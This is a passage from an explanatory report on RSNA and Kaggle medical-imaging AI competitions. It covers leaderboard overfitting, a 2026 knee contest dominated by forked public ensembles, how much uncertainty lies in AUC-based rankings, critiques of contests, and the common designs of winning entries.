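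They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private leaderboard scores was within two percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps. One of them had not divided its test data at random, and the other four had very little test data, including one with about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. The most popular of the 34 contests received more than 35,000 submissions without substantial overfitting.

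Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most closely adapted to the public data. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, public and private scores differed by about one percentage point at most, and in one contest the private scores were better. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some mild overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change the overall conclusions.

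Blum and Hardt had suggested one reason teams might overfit so little. If a team uses the public score only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last, it behaves as if the leaderboard used their Ladder method.

This is only partly reassuring for radiology contests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. The typical RSNA task had far fewer, and the aneurysm contest had less than a quarter of that number. The effective number is even smaller for rare findings, such as the bowel injuries in the abdominal trauma contest.

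Eight of RSNA's 11 contests used log loss or AUC to score at least one task, and the evidence is also weaker for these formulas. Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate how much variation to expect by chance under them, because Kaggle's published records contain only total scores. They could only inspect plots, which looked similar to those for accuracy.

The comparison also requires similar public and private test sets. Kitamura and colleagues recommend making the private set similar to the data teams have already seen, so that luck has less effect on who wins. They accept that this does not select the models that would work best at other hospitals. The 2024 lumbar spine contest was an exception, because severe narrowing was much more common in its private test set than in its public one. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from this difference in patients rather than from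 overfitting.

The 2021 brain tumour contest had one of the largest gaps between public and private scores of any Kaggle contest. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) puts the average gap at 5–10%, but describes this contest's two sets of scores as being on entirely different scales. The average is only a rough guide, because the study covers many scoring formulas and was written for a hackathon. The tumour result is easy to believe, because the scans revealed so little about the gene that teams choosing submissions by public score were choosing mostly on noise. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because it also found some overfitting to the public ones.

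### The 2026 knee leaderboard

The knee contest drew 6,299 teams. Its private test set contained about 70% of the hidden exams, and the best private score was 0.960. According to Kooklan, 1,297 teams (21%) had a private score of exactly 0.942. This was also the score of several ensembles that other entrants had published during the contest. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. Kaggle lets users copy, or fork, a public notebook and submit it as their own entry, and Kooklan forked some of these ensembles too.

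Kooklan lists the scores of all 14 of his submissions, including these ten:

| Submission | Public | Private | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.022 |
| Own second model, one of five parts | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| Own second model, all five parts | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.015 |
| Same design trained on report-derived labels only, after the deadline | 0.891 | 0.877 | 0.014 |
| Public notebook "Speedy Raptors", mixed with own five-part model | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.015 |
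| Public ensemble "RSNA_Versia_7", older version | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.016 |
| Same ensemble, mixed with own five-part model | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.015 |
| "RSNA_Versia_7", newer version | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Newer version with a small correction | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| A second public ensemble | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.016 |

All 14 of Kooklan's submissions scored between 0.014 and 0.022 lower on the private test set than on the public one. The private exams were probably somewhat harder. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because it should have affected the later, more carefully tuned entries most, but the first entry fell furthest, even though Kooklan had no earlier scores to learn from. These results come from one entrant, but they include ensembles that other people had built and tuned, and those fell by about as much as Kooklan's own models.

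The correction dealt with findings that often occur together. Knees with osteoarthritis often have a torn meniscus, so a model may raise its meniscus score whenever it detects arthritis. Kooklan subtracted a small share of the related findings' ranks from each finding's rank. On the newer ensemble, this left the public score unchanged and raised the private score from 0.942 to 0.943. A stronger correction to the second ensemble lowered the public score by 0.001 and left the private score unchanged. Kaggle shows only three decimals, so 0.001 is the smallest visible change. Kooklan does not recommend the correction.

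The change of 0.001 could still affect the ranking considerably. Kaggle listed the corrected fork at rank 582. The fork tied with 286 other teams at 0.943, and Kaggle ordered these teams by submission time. The 1,297 teams at 0.942 came next. Without the correction, the fork would have finished between rank 583 and rank 2,165, depending partly on when Kooklan submitted it.

His own models would have finished far lower. The five-part model scored 0.872, and 4,059 teams scored 0.900 or more. Mixing the five-part model into the older "RSNA_Versia_7" ensemble lowered that ensemble's private score by 0.001.

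### What a rank measures when teams share solutions

A score of 0.942 doesn't show whether a team worked for three months or forked a notebook on the last evening. Kooklan counted equal scores, not copied programs, but it is hard to see how 1,297 teams could have independently reached the same score to three decimal places. Many of them probably owe their rank mainly to finding a good public notebook and getting it to run.

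The top ten teams had private scores between 0.957 and 0.960, well above the public ensembles that Kooklan tried, so their ranks reflect something those ensembles lacked. Further down the leaderboard, a team that built everything itself could easily rank thousands of places below one that copied others' work.

Sharing also weakens the daily limit on submissions, which restricts how much one team can learn from its scores. A team that publishes a notebook passes on what it learned, and others can improve the notebook with their own submissions and publish the result. One of the ensembles that Kooklan forked combined work by at least two other entrants and gave its public score in its title. If thousands of teams choose notebooks by that score, they could overfit together without any of them exceeding the limit. The similar falls in Kooklan's table suggest that this did little damage in the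 knee contest, but it might do more in a contest with a smaller test set.

Shared predictions can also cause data leakage. Kooklan trained his five-part model on the equal mixture of report-derived labels and a public image model's predictions. The makers of the image model had divided the training exams into five groups so they could check it on exams it had not trained on, but they did not publish the groups. The exams Kooklan held back to check his own model could therefore have already influenced its training labels through the public model. In this check, the model trained on the mixed labels had an AUC of 0.876 against the experts, compared with 0.857 for the one trained on report-derived labels alone. This advantage disappeared on the private test set. Kooklan had also changed the code between the two runs, so leakage may explain only part of the advantage. He recommends that anyone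 who shares such predictions also publish the groups.

The case for sharing is still strong. Kitamura and colleagues call education the main goal of the contests, and a beginner learns more from a working program than from a score of 0.735. Kooklan could compare reports with expert labels only because another entrant had released labels for all the training exams. Sharing also gave everyone access, before the contest ended, to a model that scored within 0.018 of the winner.

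RSNA encourages openness after the contest as well. Volunteer reviewers check the prize-winning solutions, and RSNA releases the winning models under open licences. According to RSNA's results page, its 2026 award for clear, complete and well-organised code went to seventh-placed Team Barry. Entries that win no prize do not get this public scrutiny. Forks can also be hard to share. For example, Kooklan could not include the public ensembles in his code release because he had no right to redistribute their parts.

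Organisers could list the best public notebook as a reference entry on the final leaderboard. This would keep the benefits of sharing while showing readers which teams had improved on the notebook and by how much. In the knee contest, at most 581 of the 6,299 teams scored above 0.943.

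## How far a ranking can be trusted

A private score measures how well an entry did on one group of patients. If the organisers had held back different patients from the same hospitals, every score would have been slightly different, and some teams would have changed places. The gap between two teams' scores therefore means little without knowing how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### The standard error of an AUC

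In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC. This is the typical distance between the AUC measured on a sample of patients and the AUC on an unlimited number of similar patients. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ diseased and n₀ disease-free cases:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) }

Q₁ is the chance that two random diseased cases both score above one random disease-free case, which Hanley and McNeil approximate as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one diseased case scores above two disease-free ones, approximately 2A²/(1 + A).

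For example, an AUC of 0.90 measured on 100 diseased and 900 disease-free scans gives a Q₁ of 0.818 and a Q₂ of 0.853, so the three terms in the square brackets are 0.09, 0.81 and 38.33. Their sum divided by 90,000 is 0.000436, and the square root of that, the standard error, is 0.021. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 0.86 to 0.94.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of diseased scans. With 9,000 disease-free scans instead of 900, the standard error would still be 0.021. With 400 diseased scans instead of 100, it would drop to 0.011. Enriching a test set with diseased scans therefore makes the estimate more precise, even though it distorts the PPV.

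Two entries in a contest are scored on the same scans, so an unusually hard set of patients lowers both scores. If r is the correlation between the two measured AUCs, the standard error of their difference is:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If two scores each have a standard error of 0.021 and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.009. The gap would have to be about 0.018 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

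The gaps between prize places are often only a few thousandths. On the invented test set, a lead of 0.003 would be a third of a standard error, so with no other reason to prefer either entry, there would be a 37% chance that the lower-placed one was really better. The organisers would need about 39 times as many scans, or 3,900 diseased and 35,000 disease-free ones, for that lead to equal two standard errors.

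The 2026 knee contest averaged twelve AUCs, and the average varies less by chance than a single AUC. If the twelve errors were independent, averaging would divide the standard error of the difference between two teams by √12, from 0.009 to 0.0027. The top ten teams were only 0.003 apart, which suggests that another set of knees could easily have changed their order. The estimate is rough because findings in the same knee tend to occur together, which raises the error, and the leading teams' AUCs were well above 0.90, which lowers it.

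The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Some patients in the aneurysm dataset had several series, and two series from one patient provide less information than two series from different patients. The formula does not account for wrong labels, which are a separate source of error.

### Resampling the test patients

The bootstrap estimates the same kind of uncertainty for any scoring formula. A computer draws 1,500 scans at random from a private test set of 1,500, putting each scan back before drawing the next. An average sample therefore repeats some scans and leaves out about 37% of them. The computer scores and ranks all entries on this sample, and typically repeats the procedure 1,000 times. If an entry ranks between 2nd and 11th in the middle 95% of samples, its 95% rank interval is 2 to 11.

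Suppose entries A and B are tested on 1,500 scans. Only A is right on 30, only B is right on 24, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. A leads by six scans, or 0.4 percentage points. In a bootstrap, A would come out ahead in about 77% of samples and B in about 19%, with a tie in the rest. A is more likely to be the better entry, but an ordinary leaderboard would show only that it won, not how uncertain its lead is.

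*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2019) describes two invented contests, each with five algorithms and 50 test cases, that produced the same ranking. In the "ideal" contest, the best algorithm always scored between 0.9 and 1, the next between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. In the "random" contest, all the scores came from the same distribution, so the algorithms differed only by chance. When the researchers applied the bootstrap, the ideal contest's ranking never changed, while the random contest's ranking varied widely. RSNA's 2021 contest on predicting a tumour gene from MRI scans was probably closer to the random one.

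A bootstrap only resamples the patients the organisers already have, so it can't show how the ranking would change at a new hospital. It also doesn't correct for picking the best of many versions, as Kooklan points out about his own bootstrap intervals.

### Other rules, other winners

The organisers' choices can change the ranking even when the patients and entries stay the same. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, using 56 segmentation tasks from contests held in 2015. The organisers had supplied every algorithm's score on every test case, so the researchers could rank the algorithms again under different rules.

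A ranking can depend on the choice of measure. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance between two outlines, so one stray pixel can determine it. A common variant ignores the most distant 5% of points. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten under the original measure ranked first under the variant.

The rule for combining the test cases mattered too. An invented example with two entries and three scans shows why:

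| Entry | Dice, scan 1 | Dice, scan 2 | Dice, scan 3 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

B has the better mean score, but A has the better median and also wins if the organisers rank the entries on each scan and then average the ranks. A hospital worried about occasional bad failures would prefer B. In some of the 2015 tasks, almost every team changed position when the researchers changed the ranking rule. Rankings based on the mean were more stable under the bootstrap than those based on the median, and averaging scores before ranking was more stable than averaging ranks.

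For four tasks, the researchers could also switch the person who had drawn the reference outlines, which gave 13 comparisons between pairs of annotators. The ranking changed in two comparisons with Dice, six with the Hausdorff distance and eight with its variant. In the worst case, the rankings based on the two annotators' outlines were practically unrelated.

Finally, the researchers varied the test cases. When they ranked teams by Dice score, first place was stable in only 21% of tasks. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could each have won if the organisers had left out a single test case, though which case depended on the team.

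The median task in the same study's survey of 150 contests had 20 test cases, so a single case could make a large difference. RSNA's test sets are much larger, usually with hundreds or thousands of cases, and most RSNA contests require a diagnosis, not an outline. But a single scan can still matter under log loss. Giving one diseased scan a 0.001 probability of disease adds 0.014 to the average loss over 500 equally weighted answers, which could easily lose a team a prize.

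### Winners' margins in Kaggle contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, looked at eight Kaggle contests, including RSNA's on haemorrhage and SIIM's on pneumothorax. For each, they calculated the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10%, which is about 134th place in a contest with 1,345 teams. They compared this lead with the variation in the difference between the public and private scores, which they used as a measure of noise.

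In five of the eight contests, including the one on haemorrhage, the noise was larger than the winner's margin. In the pneumothorax contest, private scores were systematically lower than public ones, by more than the winner's margin. The winner beat the top-10% entry by more than the noise in only two contests, the ones on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves.

This is strong evidence that the exact order near the top means little, because the gap between first and 134th place is far wider than the gap between two prize winners. But the measure somewhat overstates the noise in the private ranking, because it combines the chance variation in both test sets, and the public set is usually the smaller and noisier one. With 700 public and 1,500 private scans, as in the earlier example, the difference between the two scores would vary about 1.8 times as much as the private score alone. Some of the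 contests' rankings might therefore look more reliable in a bootstrap of the private test set.

The 2026 knee contest would probably have passed their test. The winner scored 0.960 and the entry at the edge of the top 10% scored 0.942 or 0.943, a margin of about 0.017. The drop from public to private score varied by only 0.008 across Kooklan's 14 submissions, and by 0.002 without his first, much weaker one. One entrant's submissions are a small sample, but they suggest that the winner was better than the widely copied public ensembles, though not necessarily better than the runner-up.

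### Claims of superiority in research papers

Contest organisers at least test all entries on the same hidden cases. In ordinary research papers, the developers of a new method usually run the comparison themselves, and they seldom report how uncertain it is. In *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues checked all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than half gave no measure of variation, and only one gave confidence intervals. Yet 83% claimed that their method outperformed the best earlier ones.

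To estimate the missing intervals, the researchers needed the standard deviation of the Dice scores in each paper, which most papers did not report. Using results from an earlier contest, they found that they could predict it fairly well from the average Dice score, and they checked the prediction on 56 other contests. For the 77 papers with enough information, the median 95% interval around the best method's score was 0.03 wide, while the median lead over the next method was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's average fell within the winner's interval.

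An overlap like this doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. If both tend to do poorly on the same scans, the difference between their scores can be fairly clear even when each score is uncertain. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes into account how often two models succeed or fail on the same cases.

Suppose one classifier is right on five more of 500 images than another, a lead of one percentage point. If only the leader is right on 25 images and only the other is right on 20, the standard error of the difference is about √45, or 6.7 images, and there is roughly a 23% chance that the other classifier is really better. If those counts are seven and two, the standard error is 3 images and the chance is only about 5%.

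The 2025 study covered 126 classification papers and the same 221 segmentation papers. It estimated the probability that each paper's best method was not really better than the next one:

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Papers that ran a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
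| Papers with more than a 30% chance of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

The evidence for 86% of the claims falls short of a common standard, but those claims are not necessarily false. The 58% is more worrying, because a reader with no evidence would assume a 50% chance. The researchers had no access to the papers' raw results, so they estimated the agreement between models from other datasets. The overall findings stayed the same when they assumed more or less agreement.

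By their calculations, confirming a one-point lead in accuracy would require at least 4,000 test images. The median RSNA task from 2018 to 2023 had 570 test cases, according to Reinke and colleagues, so a lead of that size would often be doubtful in an RSNA contest too. Contest winners' results are more trustworthy than those in these papers in one respect, because the winners could not choose which competitors to compare themselves with.

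### The argument that contests don't produce useful models

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner made the best-known case against contests in *AI competitions don’t produce useful models* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), published when RSNA released its haemorrhage dataset. He defines a good model as one that works on patients it has not seen. A hidden test set can identify such a model if it is used once, but if people test many models on it, the best score is partly luck.

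He then argues that it makes no difference whether one team tests 100 models or 100 teams test one each. He compares the teams to people flipping coins. A fair coin has about a 5% chance of landing heads at least eight times in ten flips, so anyone who gets that result may suspect that the coin is special. But if 100 people each flip a fair coin ten times, about five will get that result without breaking any rules.

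Oakden-Rayner argues that contest test sets are too small to separate skill from luck. In SIIM's pneumothorax contest, the top two teams differed by 0.0014 in Dice. He calculated that confirming such a difference would take 920,000 cases, or 2.6 million after correcting for 500 submissions, but the whole dataset had about 3,200. By the same method, the winner was clearly better only than teams ranked 192nd or lower. In RSNA's pneumonia contest, which had 3,000 test images, the winner was clearly better only than teams ranked 30th or lower.

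He concludes that contests do not reliably find the best model. He also thinks they don't show which techniques are good, because nobody knows which of the leading entries used a reliable method and which happened to suit the test set.

After wide criticism, Oakden-Rayner added a note that the statistics were wrong and meant only as an illustration. The main problem is that his calculation appears to treat the two entries as if they had been tested on separate patients. If their scores on the same patients correlate at 0.9, the required number of patients falls to a tenth, or about 92,000. That is still far more than the contest had, so his point about first and second place still holds.

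The effect of luck he describes also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose 1,000 entries all have a true AUC of 0.90, their measured AUCs correlate at 0.9, and the organisers test them on the 100 diseased and 900 disease-free scans from before. The luckiest entry would score about 0.02 above the average. With ten times as many scans, it would score only about 0.007 above. The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues also suggests that large test sets largely prevent inflated scores, but they don't solve the problem of tiny gaps between entries.

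In this example, the luckiest entry still has a true AUC of 0.90. If a contest has many good entries, a lucky winner is a good model with a slightly exaggerated score. Oakden-Rayner's argument therefore supports only the conclusion that the winner may not be the best entry and that its score is probably too high, which is narrower than his title. Only a test on patients elsewhere can show whether the winner works on them.

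His own figures also show that contests can identify a leading group. In the pneumonia contest, he could not distinguish the winner from the next 28 teams, but he could distinguish it from more than 300 others. A hospital looking for a model would learn a good deal from that. He anticipated this objection and replied that the pneumothorax organisers evidently took the order seriously, because they gave $30,000 to the first team and nothing to the second. This is a fair criticism of the prize, though RSNA has since shared its prizes more widely, with nine winning teams in the aneurysm contest.

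The claim about techniques is weaker. One winner's technique may have succeeded by luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation when most of the leading teams in several contests use the same one. Oakden-Rayner also accepts in a later note that a contest can produce a useful network design, even if the particular trained model is not useful.

Contests also have benefits that do not depend on whether the best team wins. Oakden-Rayner grants that they are fun, build a community and help to find talented people, and RSNA emphasises the datasets and open-source code that remain available afterwards.

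Two medical physicists debated a similar question in *Biomedical image analysis challenges should be considered as an academic exercise* (Armato, Farahani and Zaidi, 2020). Samuel Armato argued that most contests are too short for teams to develop new methods, so teams adapt existing ones to the images and the scoring formula. He also warned that a good method can rank low because it was poorly adapted to the dataset. He saw the main benefit as what organisers publish afterwards about what worked and what didn't. Keyvan Farahani replied that contests had already changed the field, citing network designs such as ResNet that became known through the ImageNet contest. Neither defended contests as a way to find the single best model. The journal assigns sides in these debates, and the two jointly chaired a working group that runs contests, so they may have disagreed less than it seems.

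### Reporting rules, software and shared ranks

The 2018 study of rankings also found that organisers reported only 62% of the relevant details of a typical task. They explained how they calculated the ranking for only 36% of tasks, and gave information on statistical tests for 6%. Maier-Hein and her colleagues recommended that organisers publish the complete design before a contest starts.

This became a formal guideline in *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), short for Biomedical Image Analysis ChallengeS. Its checklist of 42 main items and 79 sub-items is modelled on those that medical journals require for drug trials. Organisers have to state, for example, how they calculate ranks and who had access to the test labels, and when. One item comes from a case in which people who had labelled the test data also labelled extra training data for only some of the teams.

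The MICCAI conference adopted an early version of the list, with 40 items, for its 2018 and 2019 contests. Proposals had to cover at least 90% of the items, and the median proposal covered all of them. Reporting has remained incomplete across the field. In the contests from 2018 to 2023 that Reinke and colleagues surveyed, only 19% of tasks had an adequate description of how the organisers split the data, and 74% had no information on how well the annotators agreed.

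Better reporting lets readers judge a ranking but does not make it more stable. Wiesenfarth and colleagues found 83 contests with results published in journals, and none of the publications charted the uncertainty of the ranking. They released challengeR, free software that measures stability by calculating bootstrap intervals for each entry's rank and charting which entries are clearly better than which others. They tried it on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 MICCAI contest with 19 algorithms.

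The software compares every pair of entries and corrects for the number of comparisons with Holm's method. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Nineteen algorithms make 171 pairs, but the 1,147 teams in the aneurysm contest would make more than 657,000, and almost no difference near the top would be statistically significant after the correction. Organisers of a large Kaggle contest would do better to compare only the leading 20 or so entries.

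Wiesenfarth and colleagues also describe a ranking based on how many other entries each entry significantly outperforms. Entries with the same number of wins share the better rank, so two entries tied at the top are both winners. However, an entry can still win alone without significantly outperforming the next one. If three entries score 0.960, 0.950 and 0.940, and only gaps above 0.015 are significant, the first beats only the third and the second beats none, so the first is the sole winner. A simpler rule would give joint first place to every entry that is not significantly worse than the top scorer.

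A tie of this kind means only that the test did not detect a difference between the entries, perhaps because it had too few patients. With enough patients, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore recommend testing whether an entry is better by more than a margin fixed in advance. Contest organisers would have to decide beforehand how large an improvement would matter to a radiologist.

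Kaggle's leaderboards still show a single order without intervals, even when teams have identical displayed scores. Organisers could add a rank interval for each of the leading teams without collecting new data. In 2018, Maier-Hein and her colleagues asked whether contests should announce a winner at all, but acknowledged that the chance of winning is one of the main reasons people enter.

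## What the winning entries have in common

Many of the leading teams build their programs in much the same way. For CT and MRI scans, a typical program finds the relevant part of the body and crops the scan to it. An image network then processes the slices one at a time or in short stacks, and another model combines the outputs into an answer for the whole exam. The final entry is usually an ensemble of several versions. Many entries skip the cropping, especially when the scan shows little besides the relevant organ.

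### Reading a scan slice by slice

Memory is one reason for this design. A chest CT in the 2020 pulmonary embolism contest could have more than 1,000 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, which is too much for an ordinary 3D network to process at full size.

Reading single slices also lets teams start from networks already trained on ImageNet's photographs. These networks expect three colour channels, but a CT slice has one, with a far wider range of brightness. Teams therefore fill the channels with three copies of the slice, each at a different contrast setting, much as a radiologist adjusts the contrast on screen. Shang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *An Effective Transformer-based Solution for RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection Competition*, used one setting for brain tissue, one for blood and one for soft tissue.

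For each slice, the network produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what it has detected. A sequence model then processes the features of all the slices in order. This helps because a bleed usually continues on the neighbouring slices, while a bright spot on only one slice may be noise. When Shang and colleagues added a sequence model to their slice network, the log loss on the haemorrhage contest's private test set fell from 0.095 to 0.066.

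They also counted the models in the top five entries from 2019:

| Place | Models in total | Of these, reading slices | Of these, combining slices | Private log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.0438 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.0448 |
| Third | 19 | 18 | 1 | 0.0451 |
| Fourth | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.0453 |
| Fifth | 31 | 30 | 1 | 0.0456 |

The runner-up's seven models beat entries with 19, 30 and 31, so the number of models alone did not decide the order.

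### Pan's pulmonary embolism entry

Entries to the 2020 contest had to mark the slices that showed a clot and give nine probabilities for the whole exam, including which side the clot was on and whether the heart was strained. RSNA (2020) announced that Ian Pan's team came second of 784 and that Pan also won the award for the most educational entry.

Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, who tested the clot-detecting parts at a hospital in Dresden, list 30 component models. The training order comes from Pan's code page, i-pan's *RSNA STR Pulmonary Embolism Detection*:

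| Component, in order of training | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Slice networks | 2 | Turn each slice into features and make first predictions |
| Transformers | 12 | Combine the features of all slices |
| Heart-slice classifier | 1 | Find the slices that show the heart |
| Time-distributed networks | 5 | Make the final clot predictions for the exam |
| 3D heart networks | 5 | Compare the right ventricle with the left |
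| Linear models | 5 | Adjust the heart predictions |

The transformers serve as the sequence model. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns how much each item in a sequence should influence the others. Pan used some transformers for the slice predictions and others for the exam predictions. The time-distributed networks apply the same image network to each slice in turn and then pool the results. Before training these networks, Pan made a table of the earlier models' clot and heart probabilities, presumably to choose which slices to use as input.

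Eleven of the 30 models deal only with the heart. Here Pan did narrow down the scan, finding the heart slices before comparing the two ventricles. The linear models then adjust that comparison using the predicted clot labels, which is reasonable because a large clot is more likely to strain the heart. The effort was worthwhile because the scoring formula gave heart strain a large weight.

A network's predictions tend to be too confident on scans it has trained on, so a later model trained on those predictions would learn to rely on them too heavily. Pan therefore divided the training exams into groups and took each exam's predictions from a network that had not trained on that exam.

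The seventh-placed entry's training times may explain why Pan had twelve transformers but only two slice networks. Reina reports in *RSNA STR Pulmonary Embolism Detection* that training one slice network on one part of the data took about nine hours, while training a transformer on the finished features took 10 to 15 minutes. Once a team has a good slice network, it can add transformers with very little extra training time.

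### The aneurysm entry of 2025

The entry by Shi and colleagues, which placed second in the aneurysm contest, first finds the arteries at the base of the brain. It takes slices a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way through the scan along each of three axes. A 2D network outlines the region containing the arteries on each of the nine slices. Horizontal slices show the region's width and depth, and vertical slices add its height. The program averages the edges of the outlines to get a box, crops the scan to it, and resizes the result to 224 × 224 × 224 points.

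A 3D network then processes the whole crop at once. It was trained to predict five things: two kinds of outline, the type of scan, whether there is an aneurysm, and which of the 13 locations have one.

Shi and colleagues used two kinds of outline because aneurysms take up 100 to 1,000 times less space than the arteries they grow on. A network that has to sort every point into 13 arteries and 13 kinds of aneurysm can do well while nearly ignoring the aneurysms. One output of their network outlines the 13 arteries and puts all aneurysms into a single class, whose errors count ten times as much. The other outlines each artery together with any aneurysm on it. If the first output marks a point as aneurysm and the second assigns it to the left middle cerebral artery, the point belongs to an aneurysm of that artery.

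The team used outlines in training to make the network learn the anatomy, but the program doesn't draw any when it scores a contest scan. The team had to produce most of the outlines itself, because the organisers had supplied a centre point for each aneurysm but artery outlines for only 178 cases. It put small boxes around the centre points, trained a model on them, then repeatedly corrected the model's outlines by hand and retrained it until all 4,348 training series had outlines. In the process, the team found mistakes in the official labels, such as left and right mixed up. No clinician has reviewed the new outlines.

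The hidden test scores show what each change added:

| Version | Private score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First outlines, one model | 0.813 | |
| Predictions averaged over 4 altered copies of each scan | 0.825 | 0.012 |
| Better outlines, plus artery labels from other datasets | 0.857 | 0.032 |
| 8 mirrored copies, with left and right labels swapped | 0.862 | 0.005 |
| Two models averaged | 0.867 | 0.005 |

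More than half of the total gain came from better training labels, and only about a tenth from the ensemble. Shi and colleagues did not test a version without outlines, so we can't tell from the table how much the outlining itself helped.

Pan's clot models don't crop the scan and need transformers to relate one slice to the next. The aneurysm entry crops the scan first, which makes it small enough for a 3D network to process neighbouring slices directly. It also needs far fewer models, with one to find the region and two to analyse it.

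Drwiega (2026) later took this narrowing further in *An Anatomy-Aware Staged Pipeline for Vessel-Specific Intracranial Aneurysm Segmentation*. Drwiega's program first marks every spot that might be an aneurysm, then crops tightly around each one so that the aneurysm fills much more of the image given to a second network.

### What winners do differently

*Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) studied all 80 competitions held at two imaging conferences, ISBI and MICCAI, in 2021. These were academic contests, where prize money matters less than on Kaggle, but they included the tumour-outlining half of RSNA's 2021 contest. Participants filled in a long questionnaire before they knew their rank, and 249 of the forms were usable. Only 22 came from winners, so the researchers surveyed winners again after the results and received 38 replies.

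| | Winners | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Determined to win | 64% | 40% |
| Hours of work before deciding to submit | 120 | 56 |
| Share of development time spent on failures | 10% | 5% |
| Felt they had enough time | 86% | 66% |

Winners also used ensembles more than other participants did. They combined copies of a model with different random starting points 5.6 times as often, and different kinds of models 2.5 times as often.

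In the second survey, 63% of winners trained a network on several tasks at once, and 61% built a program with several stages. Those who used several stages rated them as crucial. The aneurysm entry combines both approaches. All the winners used augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, but so did 85% of participants in the first survey.

The statistical evidence for any single habit is weak. Eight characteristics differed between winners and others at the usual 5% level, but the researchers had collected more than 100, and testing 100 would produce about five such differences by chance. None of the eight remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. With only 22 winners, the study could easily have missed real effects. Success may also cause some of the habits, since a team with good early results has more reason to be determined and keep working.

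The contest organisers judged that 43% of the winning algorithms beat the best earlier methods, but that only 11% (8% for radiology tasks) completely solved the problem. Several organisers reported that simple, established network designs kept beating complicated ones.

### Gains that carried over to later work

The most widely shared technique is pretraining, or starting from a network already trained on other images. *Chest X-ray pneumothorax segmentation using U-Net with EfficientNet and ResNet architectures* lists the top five entries in SIIM's 2019 contest. All five used U-Net, a standard design for outlining regions in images, and the winner built it around pretrained image networks. The five entries' scores ranged only from 0.8643 to 0.8679.

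It is less clear which images are best for pretraining. Winners in the survey by Eisenmann and colleagues rated pretraining on similar medical images much more important than pretraining on general images such as photographs. *A survey of the impact of self-supervised pretraining for diagnostic tasks* covers methods that learn from images without labels. In one study on RSNA's embolism data, half of these methods did better than ordinary ImageNet pretraining. But that study did not pretrain on any CT scans, so it was a weak test of pretraining on medical images.

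Outlining the anatomy before making a diagnosis has also become more common. *The TopCoW Challenge* (2023) describes a contest to outline the ring of arteries where most brain aneurysms form, and Shi and colleagues trained partly on the contest's labels. The organisers also used outlines from four leading teams to name the artery affected by an aneurysm in 12 patients, and got 10 to 12 right, depending on the team. They already knew where the aneurysms were, so this tested only the naming, but that was half of the score in RSNA's aneurysm contest.

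Both stages of the aneurysm entry use nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself. It measures properties of the training images, such as their size and the spacing between slices, then uses fixed rules to set the image resolution, network depth and other options. Researchers used to choose these by hand for every new dataset, so nnU-Net saves work outside contests too. TotalSegmentator MRI, a tool that outlines organs on MRI scans, is built on nnU-Net. Its developers in Basel applied it to 8,672 abdominal scans and won RSNA's 2025 Margulis Award for research, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI research earns RSNA’s Margulis Award*.

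### Gains that mainly serve the contest

Averaging models helps because they make partly different mistakes. If each of k models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models reduces the variance by 16% and averaging twenty reduces it by 19%. The extra fifteen models add very little but quadruple the computing time. Models from different teams probably share fewer mistakes, which may be why combining the leading mammography entries found more cancers than the best entry did alone.

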